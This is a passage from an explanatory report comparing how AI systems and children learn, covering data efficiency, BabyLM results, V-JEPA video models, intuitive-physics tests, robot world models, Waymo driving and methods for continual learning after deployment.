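| Words up to about age 12 | 100 million | Model has 400,000 times more |
| Words up to age 18 | 200 million | Model has 200,000 times more |
| All the senses up to adulthood, counted as tokens | About 100 billion | Model has 400 times more |
| Vision up to age 12, counted in bits | 2.4 quadrillion bits | Child has 15 times more |

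The last two rows differ so much because a bit of visual data is less informative than a bit of text. A child who looks at the same wall for an hour receives a lot of visual data but learns almost nothing from it, and Knoche does not correct for this kind of repetition. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that models train on. Since people born blind or deafblind also develop general intelligence, the volume of sensory data is unlikely to be the main explanation.

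### What players bring to a game

Like the objection to the Frostbite comparison, Knoche's main complaint is that the people start with experience the networks lack. He estimates that AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from 18 years of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself, whereas a person, who already knows what soldiers and walls are for, can become competitive in well under a year.

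Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps players. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to remove familiar cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible.

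| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
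| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific facts. Players coped fairly well without knowing what a key looks like, but did much worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. Many also gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

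Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine only on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions in the normal version and 6,500 in a version redrawn so that objects no longer looked familiar. A reinforcement learning program that sought out novelty needed about 4 million in each, so the redrawing cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If people slowed down elevenfold on this game, as they did in the hardest version of the larger one, they would still be ahead by a factor of about a hundred. They would also still have some useful knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left.

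The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge is a large part of why adults learn a new game so fast. But it doesn't explain how they got that knowledge. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so people had to learn this as well, and they did it with the experience of a single childhood.

Knoche thinks much of the remaining gap comes from practice in the imagination. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside that model. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds without training in the game itself, and clearly beat earlier systems that used 100 times more data.

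Byrnes doubts that this helps explain people. The chess and Go program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. He argues that even if 100 real games would have been enough to learn the rules, the other 39,999,900 still matter for understanding how it learned. People also take in little else while playing chess in their heads, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. He grants that the brain could in principle be like an enormous language model that learns efficiently because of its size, but he thinks this is wrong, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

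### Fast learners that took a long time to make

After pretraining, a model already knows a lot and can learn new things very quickly. Knoche notes that a frontier model will often learn an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the manual once.

Patel responds that companies still can't rely on in-context learning for most professional skills. They hire hundreds of experts for each skill to produce worked examples, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. He cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. If in-context learning were enough for these skills, companies would presumably not spend billions of dollars a year on such data. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

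AI companies' spending on training examples is strong evidence that a few examples don't reliably produce professional skill. It is weaker evidence of how little data would be enough, because a company that can sell a slightly more reliable product to millions of people will keep buying examples long after the model has become competent.

Models also need a lot of training data before they can learn quickly within a session. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the mechanisms behind this ability appear only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a person hears and reads by age 18. A child who has heard far less language than that can hear a new word one day and use it correctly the next.

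### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM contest compares what models can learn from a limited amount of text. In its main English track, a model may train on at most 100 million words, which the organisers consider typical of human language learning. In a smaller track, the limit is 10 million, about a year of listening at Patel's rate. Models may go through the text up to ten times.

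Models can learn grammar from this amount of data. The BLiMP test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one small way and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Charpentier and colleagues report that some 2025 entries trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in that track was 80.75% as of May 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that a human-sized dataset is enough to learn robust rules of language, though not yet by methods that plausibly resemble a child's.

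Other abilities lag a long way behind. In the 10-million-word track, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list the leading public entries as of 8 September 2026:

- On grammar they scored between 67 and 73.
- On keeping track of objects that move from box to box, they scored between 17 and 29. The 2025 version of this test offered five possible answers, so guessing would give about 20.
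- On everyday physical common sense they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing gives 37.5.

The best overall score was 42.25, which is an average of nine measures on different scales, not the percentage of English the model had learned. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine built that entry, and its previous model had scored 42.02. The best entry from anyone else scored 41.80.

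Training on ten times more text helps less than one might hope. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score in the 100-million-word track on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.54, where guessing would score 50. The 2025 entries also trailed people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Charpentier and colleagues single out a study by Askari and colleagues, in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers.

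These entries understate what current methods can do, since most teams have small budgets and the rules limit how many times a model can train on the same text. Still, they suggest that grammar alone doesn't require trillions of words, so the largest ratios exaggerate how badly machines learn language. Small children keep track of where a toy went and know roughly what will happen if they drop it, but models trained on about as many words as a child hears still do little better than guessing on questions about such things. Knoche's objections affect this comparison least, because it doesn't require converting between units or experience levels, though his point that a child's words come with sights and sounds still applies.

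### When one training run serves everyone

Patel himself doubts that this inefficiency matters much for common kinds of office work. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because the result would be one programmer who could work on one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

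Suppose it costs $50 million to gather the data and train a model in some skill. If customers use the skill a billion times, that adds five cents to each use. If the skill is a procedure that only one firm follows, and its staff need help with it 50,000 times, each use costs $1,000, and it would be cheaper to show a new employee how to do it. Spreading the cost also doesn't help with work that nobody can practice many times.

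Knoche similarly argues that even if models stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people forever, that would not prevent rapid automation. People would keep an advantage only where automating a job costs more than the wages it saves, or where the work changes faster than models can learn it through training or in context.

This argument is economic, so it is most relevant under an economic definition of AGI. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that needs a million examples is no more intelligent under his definition, however many customers it has.

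One reader told Patel that worrying about data efficiency is like building a career on fixing your weaknesses instead of using your strengths. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works. But he thought that if models are this useful without learning efficiently, models that learned efficiently and could still be copied and run in huge numbers would be "far scarier and wilder".

The share of the economy on each side of the boundary depends on how often ordinary jobs involve something new. Patel thinks this happens daily even in software engineering, the job many expect AI to automate first, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

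## Can AI learn from sight, sound and movement as a child does?

Children hear words while looking at things, holding them and dropping them, which may be why they learn so much more from a hundred million words than the BabyLM models do. If so, a model that learns from video or from controlling a robot should pick up some of what text leaves out. Researchers have tried this with internet video, recordings from cameras on babies' heads, and robot arms, and the results vary widely.

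### How a model learns from unlabelled video

Most video comes with no description of what is happening in it, so developers hide part of a clip and train a network to predict the missing part. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which belongs to what Dupoux and his co-authors call System A. The best-known models of this kind are Meta's V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture) family, which grew out of LeCun's 2022 proposal. Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained the second version on more than a million hours of internet video (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025), about ten times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake.

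One training step goes like this:

1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames, each 256 pixels wide and high, and cuts it into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. This gives 2,048 blocks.
2. It removes some of the blocks and passes the rest to a network called the encoder, which turns each block into a list of numbers, its features.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these features along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the features of the missing blocks.
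4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the features that the predictor should have found.
5. The training algorithm measures the difference and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it. The copy's weights then move slightly towards the encoder's new ones.

In symbols, with x for the clip with blocks missing and y for the complete clip, training looks for the weights that

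minimise ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ stands for the position markers. Ē is the copy, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over the missing blocks only. "sg", short for "stop-gradient", means that the algorithm doesn't change the copy to reduce the error.

Without such a precaution, training could end in what researchers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same features, so the predictor is always right but the model has learned nothing.

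Predicting the missing pixels themselves would rule out this shortcut. But much of what happens in a video is unpredictable and doesn't matter. When a car drives past a tree, the car's path is fairly easy to predict, but the exact position of each leaf is practically impossible to predict. A model that has to get every pixel right uses much of its capacity on the leaves, while predicting features lets the encoder leave them out.

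Planning with features is also faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a robot controlled by a version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to choose each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

The newest main version is V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that its predecessor recognised actions well but captured only patchy information about where things were in the picture. They suspected this was because the visible blocks didn't count towards the training error, so they added a second error term for those blocks. The score on a test of labelling every part of a picture rose from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100, but action recognition accuracy fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the training at several depths of the network recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With more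 images, a larger model and higher resolution, the final version reached 47.9 on the labelling test and 77.7% on action recognition.

Some of these parts may be unnecessary. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler related model without the copy or the predictor. The model learns to give a cropped view of a clip the same features as the full view, and a mathematical constraint on how the features spread out prevents collapse. It matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on the same data with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing power. Surprisingly, its accuracy at recognising objects rose from 33.9% when the encoder processed every block of the picture to 47.6% when it processed only one in twenty.

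Such a large saving in little more than a year is a reason not to treat today's computing requirements as fixed. But this kind of training doesn't capture everything. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes a "velocity blind spot" in models that learn by predicting the features of a single next frame. One still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling.

### Learning from a baby's head camera

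Internet video differs from what a child sees because someone has chosen what to film, held the camera steady and often explained what is going on. In "Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child" (*Science*, 2024), Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues tested what a model can learn from a child's actual experience. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn on one child's head between about 6 and 25 months of age.

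The model learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time. In the test, it was given a written word, such as "ball", and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a general learning method with no built-in knowledge of objects or words can learn what some words refer to from recordings of a small part of one child's life.

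But the pictures in that test came from the same child's recordings. On clean pictures of objects from other sources, the model scored only about 35%. A child who knows the word "ball" can usually apply it to a ball in a shop.

A larger experiment suggests that this second figure is more informative. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model, one to match pictures with speech and the other to produce captions. They used 863 hours of BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old. They trained the same models on three other collections with similar numbers of pictures and sentences. The test had about 3,700 two-choice questions on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, with vocabulary taken from each model's training data.

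| Training data | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Babies' head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with written captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Children are far ahead of this at the ages in the recordings. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley found in 2012 that babies of 6 to 9 months tend to look at the right picture when a parent names a common food or body part. By 30 months, most children combine words into short sentences.

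The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference. At 12 waking hours a day, 863 hours is about ten weeks of a baby's life, and a six-month-old has been awake for perhaps twice that long. The models lack a reliable connection between what people say and what the camera shows. For example, a parent may say "shall we go and find your shoes?" when no shoes are in view.

Lin and colleagues measured how well speech fits the picture on a scale from 0, meaning no better than speech from a random moment, to 1. The captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the babies' recordings 0.012. They measured this with an existing AI model, which may have missed connections that a person would notice, but the difference is very large.

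They also deliberately paired captions with the wrong photographs. The matching model's score barely changed with a quarter of the captions shuffled, and it still reached 61.2% with three quarters shuffled. It fell to chance only when every caption was wrong. These models can therefore tolerate a lot of noise, and a baby's surroundings are even noisier.

A text model trained only on the speech from the babies' recordings scored 72.4% on language tests, where guessing gives 50%. Training it on pictures as well lowered its score slightly. This goes against the common hope that sight and language will improve each other as soon as a model has both.

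Lin and colleagues suggest several things that might help, including attention to gaze and pointing, a memory for what someone mentioned a minute ago, and a link between words and the effects of actions, all of which babies have. Head-camera footage shows where the child's head is facing, but a model trained on it can't choose what to pick up, so the experiment doesn't show what a learner could do in the same hours if it controlled its own actions. It does show that current methods need more than recordings of a childhood to learn as a child does.

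### Testing physics by surprise

To test whether a four-month-old thinks a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen, psychologists show the baby one possible scene and one impossible one, and measure how long the baby looks at each. Longer looking suggests surprise, so if the ball never comes out and the baby stares, the baby probably expected it to.

A video model can take almost the same test. The program shows it part of a video, has it predict the features of the next frames and compares the prediction with the real features. The size of the error measures surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption that a model that has captured how the physical world works should make smaller errors on possible videos than on impossible ones. The two videos in a pair are otherwise identical, so a general tendency to make larger errors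 on red balls, for example, won't affect the result.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that the first V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test. It equalled or beat people on every property in the hidden part of that test. Language models that could process video and a model that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks.

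Even a version trained on 128 hours of video scored above chance. Many psychologists think babies have some built-in knowledge of objects. The network had no such knowledge and still learned that objects don't vanish, which weakens one argument for that view but doesn't show how babies come to know the same thing.

The results were weaker on two other collections, where accuracy was 66% and 62%. Garrido and colleagues also found no clear improvement over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

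*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor to IntPhys, which had simple scenes and came from the same laboratory. The new test has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and cameras that sometimes turn away and back. They cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four, and the same motion can be possible in one video and impossible in another. For example, a silver ball can roll straight down a clear path but not through a brick, so a model can't succeed by learning that straight rolling looks normal.

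| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If anything, the scoring favoured the models. Each model's score on the main set is the best of several runs, while the human score is a majority vote of three people who had been told very little about the task.

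This is a steep drop for a model that had seemed to outperform humans. V-JEPA may have learned only how simple shapes move in simple scenes. Another possible explanation is that the models' memory is too short. The videos last about ten seconds, and some of these models take in only 16 frames at a time, so an object may be hidden for longer than the model can keep track of it. In that case, the models may already have learned some of the physics but need a longer memory. The advantage of predicting features over pixels also shrinks to a few points on the harder test.

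All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 perform. Sight still seems to be a weak spot, since mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 set of questions that people find easy.

Researchers have also been making the tests harder to game. A test called MVP uses pairs of nearly identical videos with the same question and opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing gives about 25%. V-JEPA 2, joined to a language model, reached 44.5%, which Assran and colleagues report as the best result for a model of its size. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) cautions that a model may do well because it is sensitive to how videos usually unfold in time, without having learned anything about solidity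 or permanence in particular.

### From watching to doing

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could match adults at board games and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel easy to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The paradox is more striking now that AI has proved famous theorems but still can't reliably unload a dishwasher.

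A person controlling a robot arm and watching through its cameras can usually do useful things with it within hours. The same arm may fail at those tasks when a program controls it, so the trouble is not only with the motors and grippers.

The argument is limited because an operator brings decades of experience with objects, a weakness it shares with LeCun's example of the teenager learning to drive. Most robot hands also have little sense of touch, and an operator would struggle to thread a needle with them. But the argument seems right for picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf. Developers also train robots on recordings of people steering them through such jobs.

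Video models can make use of these recordings. To turn V-JEPA 2 into a controller, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Its job was to predict how the features of a scene would change after a given movement of the arm. The result is a world model, and planning with it takes three steps. A person provides a picture of the desired result. The program tries out many possible sequences of movements in the model and looks for the one that

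minimises ‖ ẑ − z_goal ‖₁

where ẑ stands for the predicted features at the end of the sequence and z_goal for the features of the picture. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and plans afresh. It picked up and moved objects in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training, although it needed pictures of intermediate stages to do so.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) applies this approach on a much larger scale. The team trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded action, a little over three years of full-time work. They then tested the models on a real robot arm, giving them only a single picture of the final result. For comparison, they ran two models from Physical Intelligence that take written instructions. The newer one, π0.5, had tidied kitchens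 and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes in its developer's own 2025 tests.

| Success on a real robot arm | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 60% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick up and place elsewhere | 27% | 21% | 53% | 40% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a picture and a sentence are different ways of setting a goal, but π0.5's results are surprising on their own. It moved an object to another place, which requires grasping and lifting it, in more than half its attempts. Yet when told only to lift the object, it never succeeded. A two-year-old who can put a toy in a box can also pick it up when asked. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in the robot recordings used to fine-tune π0.5, which are mostly of picking and placing.

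RoboJEPA doesn't have this problem, but it fails in nearly three out of four attempts to pick up an object and place it. It also needs several seconds to plan, even with many processors working at once. The trials took place at a laboratory bench with two cameras, which is much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The trend is more encouraging for people who think scale will be enough. Larger models did better at all three tasks. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones held on. In simulation, skills appeared in a regular order as training compute increased. Learning to move the arm to a given position took about 10²⁰ computing operations. Learning to get around a kitchen appliance took 10 to 100 times as many, and learning to push an object towards a target took about 100 times as many.

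Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the smaller models' prediction errors that correctly forecast the errors of the larger ones:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the computing power used in training, and A, α and γ are constants. E is the error that would remain however much computing power they used. The largest models' error is already close to E, so adding computing power with the same data and training method won't help much more. But E fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

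More data would presumably help too, but it is expensive to collect, because people don't upload the motor commands behind their movements to the internet. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 150 times the length of all the recorded action that RoboJEPA learned from.

### A model that adjusts while it works

A child who picks up an unexpectedly heavy jug corrects her grip at once. The world models described so far don't adapt in this way because their parameters stay fixed while the robot works. If the jug is heavier than anything in the training data, the model's predictions will be wrong at every step, and the robot will keep using them to plan.

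*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), from New York University and LeCun's company AMI Labs, describes a simple remedy. After each set of movements, the program compares its prediction with what happened, makes one small adjustment to the last layers of its network based on the five most recent experiences, and plans again. It needs no reward or human label, because the next camera image provides the right answer. The adjustment adds at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) presented the system in November as a world model that keeps learning after training ends.

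In simulated worlds, models succeeded more often when they could adjust their weights than when their weights were fixed. In one world, a disc has to push a block into position. A model trained on a thousand recordings of one block shape succeeded in 28.1% of trials with fixed weights and in 60.8% when it could adjust them. A fixed model trained on sixteen times as many recordings succeeded in 43.5%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, adjusting the weights raised the success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, and adjusting a different layer raised it to 78.7%.

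This is some of the best evidence that learning from one's own actions can replace a large amount of training data. It is also the kind of learning that Dupoux and his colleagues said was missing, in which prediction and action correct each other.

The experiment falls well short of a child's learning in two ways. First, adjustment helped less when the block changed from grey to red, probably because the model had been using colour to tell the block from the target. The model can tune features it already has but can't easily acquire new ones. Second, the program starts every trial from the original model, so it loses whatever it learned about one maze before the next. A child who has carried one heavy jug can use that experience when lifting another.

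### Twenty thousand years of driving

Driving is the physical skill in which AI has gone furthest outside the laboratory. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. A typical American driver, at about 13,500 miles a year, would take 20,000 years to drive that far. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the distance is too great for luck to explain the result.

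On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

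Most drivers have rarely, if ever, seen a line of police cars moving slowly across every lane. They still understand it because they know from life outside driving what police do, and can guess that the police want them to stay behind. A system trained mainly on driving needs a similar case in its data, or an engineer who anticipated the situation.

The cars still drive well. People misread road closures too, and they injure each other far more often. The 82% matters more for safety, but the incident with the police cars matters more for judging general intelligence, because it shows that a very skilled system can still fail to work out an unusual situation. Byrnes's test of learning to drive in 30 hours instead requires modest skill, built quickly on broad understanding.

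### Does general intelligence need the senses?

Robots clearly need to see and feel, but it is less clear whether a system needs to do so in order to think. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. Harnad argued that at least some words must get their meaning from a connection, through the senses, to things in the world, and that other words can then build on these. By this reasoning, a model that learned only from text would have the same problem as the person with the dictionary.

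People born blind make the simplest version of this argument hard to accept. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described blind children who used even words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. For one blind girl, looking meant exploring with the hands. When told to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back.

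Blind adults also know a lot about how things look. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted people knew about animals. The two groups largely agreed about shape and size, and agreed least about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn such facts from descriptions, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. The blind participants seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was.

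Even a person who can neither see nor hear can learn a great deal. Helen Keller lost both senses at 19 months, and later earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books.

Keller didn't need vast numbers of images and sounds, but her case is not evidence that a mind can do without senses. She could see and hear for her first 19 months, and she could still touch, smell and move after that. Her account of learning that things have names fits Harnad's view rather well. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, so she linked the word to the thing by touch, where most children would use sight.

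Language models are the closest available test of what can be learned without senses, since no person has ever grown up without any. Models that learned mostly from text can describe what a colour looks like and prove theorems, which suggests that a great deal of abstract thinking doesn't require a body. But people with bodies wrote that text, so the models may be relying on those people's experience of the world, much as a blind person can learn the colour of a flamingo from sighted people.

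How much this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of theirs, so a system could meet it without ever handling an object. If general intelligence includes all the work that people are paid for, the robot results count heavily against the claim that it is near. Chollet's definition is about how much a learner gets out of its experience, so the choice of senses is secondary. Keller learned a language through touch from a teacher who responded to her, while models trained on BabyView's pictures and speech from 31 childhoods could barely match a noun to a picture.

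## Can AI systems learn on the job?

Most released AI systems can improve with experience only by keeping records of it, and so far these records have helped modestly and inconsistently. A new employee also takes notes, but after six months she no longer needs to look most of them up. Continuing to train an AI system while it works is the obvious way to give it the same ability, but training a neural network on something new tends to erase what it learned before.

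### Why new lessons erase old ones

Imagine a network with only two weights, one for tea and one for biscuits. It predicts a café bill by adding up the weights of whatever the customer ordered, and both weights start at zero.

1. The network sees that tea and a biscuit cost £4 together. Nothing in the bill shows how to divide the £4, so training raises both weights equally, to 2 each.
2. It then sees that tea alone costs £3. Training raises the tea weight to 3 and leaves the biscuit weight at 2.
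3. For tea and a biscuit, the network now predicts £5. Learning the second fact has spoiled the first.

Weights of 3 for tea and 1 for biscuits would fit both facts. Training on the second fact alone can't produce them, because a bill for tea contains no information about biscuits. If the network trains on the two bills in turn, the biscuit weight falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, and gradually approaches 1.

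When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding one, then sums that involved adding two, and learning the second set ruined its performance on the first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the problem is just as hard to avoid in today's language models and may be worse in larger ones. Developers can mix old training material with the new, but this is slow and expensive when the old material is most of the internet.

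People forget too, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget how to cook. The usual explanation is that the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, which lets the neocortex learn them mixed in with older ones.

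The best-known evidence that people can learn a skill without remembering the practice comes from Henry Molaison. In 1953, surgeons removed much of his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. He kept many older memories but could form almost no new memories of events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. A language model that can save notes is almost the reverse, because it can look up what happened yesterday but is no more skilled than it was before.

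### Keeping everything in the context window

*Continual Learning Exam*, a test of AI agents on professional work, describes learning after release with one formula, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes as:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the harness keeps outside them. An update rule U takes the experience e and produces new values of both. In most released systems, only s changes.

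The simplest version keeps the whole history in the context window, where every detail is available to the model and it can learn quickly. Transformer estimated that the context window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 25 novels.

However, a context window takes up a lot of memory. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the window, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. Pretraining stores only about 0.075 bits per token, calculated by dividing the size of the weights by the 15 trillion tokens of training text. That is 35 million times less than the context window uses per token.

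Newer designs store the context window's contents more efficiently, but work produces a lot of tokens. An hour of video takes about a million, so watching someone's screen for a 40-hour week would take about 40 million.

### Writing notes

Notes that the harness saves for later sessions take up far less room, and they clearly help overall. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models, and every kind of memory beat having none. But adding a specialised memory system to the harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

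Notes can also interfere with one another, as lessons in the weights do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repaired several recurring kinds of faulty code and saved instructions for later. An instruction that helped with one kind could hurt with another. When the agent looked only at notes from the same kind of problem, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In another 27 comparisons, the agent with sorted notes beat one with unsorted notes by 0.063 and one that never updated its notes by 0.055, so updating notes without sorting them was slightly worse than not updating them.

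Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all. He imagines a saxophone teacher who lets a student make one attempt, writes instructions based on what went wrong, and gives them to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. In his example, no student learns to play, however good the instructions become.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that a model can have millions of words of instructions and can write programs to use as tools. He is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This is a good reply, because a program doesn't have to be relearned each time. But somebody has to state the skill precisely enough to program it, and it is hard to see how an agent would write a program to detect when a client is about to walk away.

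### Changing the weights

Developers can already change a model after pretraining with little compute by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which they freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes can improve the recipes, but it would take an absurd number of them to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

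Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that keeps training while the model reads. For each piece of text, the system produces a key, k, which works like an index entry, and a value, v, which is the content to store. The memory M should return v when it receives k. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², and a large error means the text was surprising. The memory then changes as follows:

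Sₜ = η·Sₜ₋₁ − λ·∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)·Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

∇ℓ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error, and λ sets the step size. η carries over some of the previous surprise, so the memory also stores what came just after a surprising event. α makes old contents fade. The main model's weights stay fixed.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this idea from two speeds of learning to several. Some parts of the network change constantly and others only occasionally, a design modelled on the brain. Google tested it in Hope, a model with up to 1.3 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, so Hope's success is only weak evidence that the method would work at their scale.

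A method that could be applied to today's largest models is on-policy self-distillation, which uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The model works on a job for a long session and builds up a detailed history in its context window.
2. One copy, the teacher, keeps this history. Another copy, the student, starts without it.
3. The student attempts a task from the job.
4. At every token, the program compares the student's predictions with those the teacher would have made at the same point.
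5. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that

minimise E[ Σ KL( p_θ(next | x, y) ‖ p(next | c, x, y) ) ]

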